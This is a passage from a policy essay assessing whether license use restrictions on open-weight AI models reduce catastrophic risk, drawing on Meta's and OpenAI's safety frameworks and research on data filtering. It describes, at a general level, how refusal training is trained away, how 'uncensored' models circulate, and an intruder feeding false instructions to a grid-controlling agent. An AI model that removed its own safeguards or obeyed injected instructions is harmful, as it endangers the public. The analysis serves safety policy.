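Both claims are plausible. The 30% in the example is close to the best result in the Australian warning trials, where people were deciding whether to click on an advertisement for pornography. If the clause deters 1% of the 100,000 persuadable users instead of 30%, the chance of an attempt falls only from 66.7% to 66.4%. Also, a user with a one-in-100,000 chance of attempting mass murder is probably someone who might become dangerous in a rare crisis, and a person in that state is unlikely to think about a license they accepted months earlier.

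The formula also treats attackers' decisions as independent, although attackers imitate each other. It ignores that the police may catch some of them before they act, and it counts attempts, most of which might fail.

### If models give unskilled people dangerous abilities

A catastrophe requires someone who both wants to cause it and can. Most people could not make a biological weapon even if they wanted to, so the risk from persuadable users is low whether or not a license prohibits weapons development. A model that could guide a beginner through the work would weaken that protection.

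Multiplying each person's chance of trying by their chance of succeeding shows the effect. The example again has ten committed actors and 100,000 persuadable users. At first, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time if a committed actor makes it and 0.01% of the time if a persuadable user does. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 1.0%, and the clause barely changes it. Then a developer publishes a model that gives everyone a 10% chance of success. The yearly chance rises to 10.4%, or to 7.7% if the clause deters 30% of the persuadable users.

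So a use restriction could matter most for a model that makes unskilled people dangerous. But in this example, publishing the model adds more than nine percentage points of risk, and the restriction removes fewer than three. A developer that expected its license to prevent that much harm would have a strong reason not to publish the weights.

Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Users can remove such safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

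Beginners don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organizations with resources comparable to the model's developer. It points out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users then only need to download.

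The argument also applies to removing a model's safety measures. Llama 4's ban on doing so fails for everyone as soon as one capable person ignores it and shares the altered file. That person need not want to hurt anybody, since many people dislike refusals on principle or find them annoying. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available.

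### How the functions apply to different attackers

The people who might cause a catastrophe differ in how much help they need, what they fear and whether anyone can find them. Nobody has measured what use restrictions contribute in each case, so the table gives rough judgments.

| Route to catastrophe | Deterrence | Norms | Takedowns | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State weapons programs | None | Slight, through foreign contractors | Hours or days of delay | None |
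| Terrorist groups | None | Almost none | Some delay for groups without technical skill | None |
| Lone attackers | Almost none | Almost none | Possibly useful against beginners | None |
| Criminal gangs | Almost none | Slight, through suppliers | Slight delay | Almost none |
| Lawful users who deploy systems recklessly | Substantial for some companies | Moderate, through engineers and managers | Little | Moderate, through promises to repay losses |

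The liability column covers the effect on users. In every row, a developer that feels protected by its license may also take less care before release, which would increase the risk.

State programs are the easiest case. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's current policy on catastrophic risk, includes a scenario in which a group with extensive resources uses AI to develop a new biological agent faster. A government running such a program would already be violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and a software license would not stop it. It could save a copy of any model on the day of release, and the larger states could also train their own.

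Terrorist groups expect long prison sentences or death, so a civil claim adds no further deterrent. According to a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the organization Tech Against Terrorism ran a pilot test of how willing AI models were to help terrorists and how useful that help was. It found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, which people have altered to stop them from refusing requests.

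Among malicious users, a takedown is most likely to hinder a lone attacker with little technical skill. This attacker may depend on a ready-made version of a model with its safeguards removed, and on instructions for running it. Llama 4's license bans removing safety measures, which gives a hosting platform a reason to delete such a version even if the platform's own rules allow it. This is probably the best argument that a license clause could help prevent a catastrophe caused by malicious use.

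A takedown under a use restriction depends on the platform knowing that the restriction applies. Tse and colleagues warn that the original model's use restrictions are often not reliably attached to altered models when they reach hosting platforms. Other copies usually remain after a takedown, and an attacker needs only one. A platform could also use its own rules to ban altered models that help with biological weapons, which would cover models under the MIT license too.

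Criminal gangs mostly want money, and few would benefit from a pandemic. They could still cause a catastrophe by disabling hospitals or a power grid for ransom, perhaps without intending so much damage. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate their operations, and such attackers don't worry about breach of contract.

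Meta's current framework counts large-scale fraud as catastrophic if it causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, for example through automated scams that groom thousands of victims at once. Fraud is an unusual case because its losses add up victim by victim, so they would fall roughly in proportion to the number of gangs deterred. Use restrictions could therefore help even if some gangs ignored them. But the gangs already accept the risk of prison, and those that continued could target the victims of any that stopped.

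### Lawful users who deploy systems recklessly

A catastrophe could also begin with a company that means no harm. Suppose an electricity company connects an AI agent to the controls of its grid to save on staff costs. The engineers test it for a few weeks, see no problems and stop checking its decisions. Then it misreads a sensor during a storm and shuts down the wrong lines, or an intruder feeds it false instructions. Meta's framework describes a related danger, in which an AI system running a power grid or water treatment plant causes harm because it behaves maliciously or someone attacks it.

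A company that wants to use Llama to operate critical infrastructure has lawyers, assets, insurance and a reputation. Meta's Llama policy forbids that use, and the company's lawyers would probably find the clause before the project began. The objection that restrictions bind only law-abiding users fails in this case, because law-abiding users are the ones creating the danger.

The formula can also give a more favorable result. Suppose 50 companies plan to use a model in critical infrastructure, and each would have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 4.9% per year. If a license clause persuades 30 of them to drop their plans, the chance falls to 2.0%. None of the companies wants a disaster, so no group of committed actors keeps the risk high.

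But a company that stops using Llama can continue the project with another model. If 15 of the 30 install an equally risky model under an unrestricted license, 35 dangerous systems remain in use and the chance is 3.4%. The clause also stops careful companies, some of which might have made the grid safer.

A ban on a whole industry is therefore a crude way to prevent recklessness. A license could instead require companies that use the model in critical infrastructure to test the complete system, ensure that a person can override it, and report serious failures. Companies would have less reason to look for another model if they could comply at a reasonable cost. Developers would still have trouble checking compliance, but a utility's insurer or regulator could also ask for evidence of it.

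Even a careful company might miss some dangers. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that further training on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. An electricity company that trains a model on its maintenance records could make it less safe without realizing it. A ban on removing safety measures doesn't clearly cover this case, but a duty to retest the model after training would.

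Tse and colleagues also warn that many applications may share flaws because they use the same few open models. A shared flaw could make all the companies in the example fail during the same storm. Reducing their number from 50 to 20 would then make the disaster smaller but no less likely. Each company would also have to install any fix itself.

Reckless deployment could also lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. It is unclear how much open weights add to this risk. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. That limits what a license can do, since a developer's own engineers don't need one to run their model.

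Meta initially gave this route less attention. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, criticized the company's 2025 framework for covering only misuse. Meta added loss of control the following year.

A law would restrict AI use in critical infrastructure more reliably than a license would. It could cover every model, whatever its license, and inspectors could enter control rooms to check compliance. But legislatures can take years to pass a law, while a developer can add a license clause the day it releases a model. Until then, a clause that makes some companies pause is a modest benefit.

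### What Meta counts as protection

If use restrictions prevented catastrophes, developers would probably mention them when explaining why a model is safe to release. Meta is a good test because its lists of forbidden uses are among the longest.

In the first version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) sorted its most advanced models into three levels of risk. It would release a model with moderate risk but not one with high risk, meaning a model that gave significant help toward a catastrophic attack. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack if it couldn't reduce the risk.

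Meta gave four examples of ways to reduce risk: training the model further, filtering out misuse and responding to it, screening users against sanctions lists and blocking some locations, and releasing the model in stages. It did not list a license or an acceptable use policy. Screening does little to restrict access to open weights, since anyone who has the file can pass it to a person in a blocked country.

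The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this version in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the update more rigorous. The threshold for high risk is now more cautious, because a model meets it if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if it isn't the only thing that makes one possible. However, the release rule for high-risk models is more permissive. It changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided that Meta has shown that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

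The change makes the definition of a safeguard more important. Meta says safeguards must withstand realistic attacks for the planned type of release. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who try to trick the model through its normal interface, and for open weights it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Before an open release, Meta plans to train its own models in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable an attacker could make them.

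A license clause can't pass that test. An attacker willing to retrain a model for weapons work has already decided to break the license, so the clause doesn't make the attack any harder. Meta again leaves licenses and acceptable use policies out of its safeguards against catastrophe.

Refusal training has a similar problem when the weights are public. One example Meta gives of its standards for biological risk is that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under each of several typical attacks. Those figures mean little for a downloaded model if the user can train the refusals away. Meta's promise to consider such users is the more demanding standard for an open release.

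Four months after publishing the new framework, Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache license. The company evidently thought the model was safe enough to publish without use restrictions.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the Apache license and a separate usage policy. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing or to be more harmful, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

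OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to do what such an attacker would do. Wallace and colleagues imagined a team with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They gave the larger model two kinds of additional training:

- To remove its refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it remained about as capable as before on general tests.
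- To increase its dangerous abilities, they trained it to search the web for biological information and to solve hacking puzzles, using specialist data in both subjects.

OpenAI then compared the altered model with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, High means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one biology test and scored lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

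The hacking results were weaker. On simulated networks that required a complete attack, neither the altered model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. The extra training made little difference, partly because the original model had not refused any of the hacking tasks.

OpenAI concluded that the models remained below its High level and added little to the dangers of the open models already available. Wallace and colleagues also call the added danger small, but they acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence, including limited training data and tests that mostly measured harmless skills resembling dangerous ones. They warn that a series of releases could make the total risk high even if each one adds only a little.

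In this assessment, the researchers assumed, as critics do, that a committed attacker would ignore the usage policy, and asked how much damage that attacker could do. That is a sensible way to assess a catastrophic risk. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe models from the summer of 2025.

### What governments and scientific panels count as protection

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act if those risks grew. It also suggested that a public body might approve licenses before release, which could give licenses a role in safety, but it offered no evidence that license terms had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

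According to Tse and colleagues, China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks and their security duties. This is official support for use restrictions as one measure among several, but it doesn't show that they stop attackers.

Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, an organization in China that studies AI safety, and for the model developer Z.ai. They report the committee's recommendation, but their own advice relies on measures that take effect before release or remain in the weights. They note that a developer who publishes the weights gives up identity checks, filtering and oversight of how people deploy the model, and they don't count license terms as a substitute for these controls.

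Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. None of the developments the report highlights concerns use restrictions. Those developments include safeguards that companies added because of biological risks, and safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025.

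The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes defense in depth, which combines safeguards so that one can stop an attack that gets past another. A defender of use restrictions might call a license another layer. It is one for the electricity company, whose lawyers may stop a project that its engineers approved, but not for a committed actor. Two independent safeguards that each stop half of all attackers let a quarter through, and adding a clause that stops none of them would still let a quarter through.

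None of these companies or bodies reports a measured reduction in catastrophic risk from use restrictions. That doesn't prove the restrictions have no effect, and the frameworks deal mainly with attackers, whom restrictions are least likely to influence. But if Meta and OpenAI believed restrictions would work, they had good reason to mention a protection that takes so little effort.

### What developers can do before release

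The alternatives that act before release don't depend on the user's cooperation. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers first searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. In one version of the filter, they removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, they used a small AI model during the final stage to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

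The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this through 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

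Filtering has a clear advantage over a license clause because it affects everyone who downloads the model. If filtering discourages half of the attempts by both the ten committed actors and the 100,000 persuadable users in the earlier example, the chance of at least one attempt falls from 67% to 42%, compared with 55% for the clause. With only 1,000 persuadable users, filtering cuts the chance from 10.5% to 5.4%, while the clause cuts it to 10.2%. The 50% is invented, like the other figures, but no plausible effect on persuadable users would let the clause match filtering in the second case.

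A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request or connected the model to a search tool. No defense the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined extra training with information supplied this way. The researchers tested only small models and measured their knowledge with questions about related topics, not by asking people to carry out laboratory work.

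Lightly filtering training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that reduction, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

Filtering is also harder in some subjects than in others. A model can do most office work without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. But the skills for finding and exploiting security flaws overlap heavily with those for fixing them, so removing them would make the model less useful to people defending computer systems. Biologists working on vaccines may also need some of what a filter removes, though they can give the model the relevant papers.

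Withholding the weights is more dependable, because an attacker then has to use the hosted model, steal the weights or find another model. According to the November 2025 update, skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. But a company that discovers a successful method can block it for all users of its hosted model at once.

Withholding the weights also denies them to everyone else. Tse and colleagues list what open weights make possible, including independent safety research, private use of sensitive data, versions for neglected languages, and security work on a defender's own computers. The protection is also temporary. If open models trail the best hosted ones by less than a year, withholding the leading models' weights may provide months to fix software flaws or improve screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

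A developer can release a model in stages, publishing the weights last, and can stop if the tests go badly. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Because of the model's potential for misuse, the company first let selected security partners test it under controlled conditions. It then opened a hosted version to more people, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

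Legal terms are more useful during such a trial than after a public release. The developer knows who its partners are, each has signed an agreement, and the developer can cut off access to anything it hosts. If it gives partners the weights, the most important clause is the ban on sharing them. A partner with a business to protect will probably comply, but one leak is enough to make the model public, as happened with Meta's first Llama.
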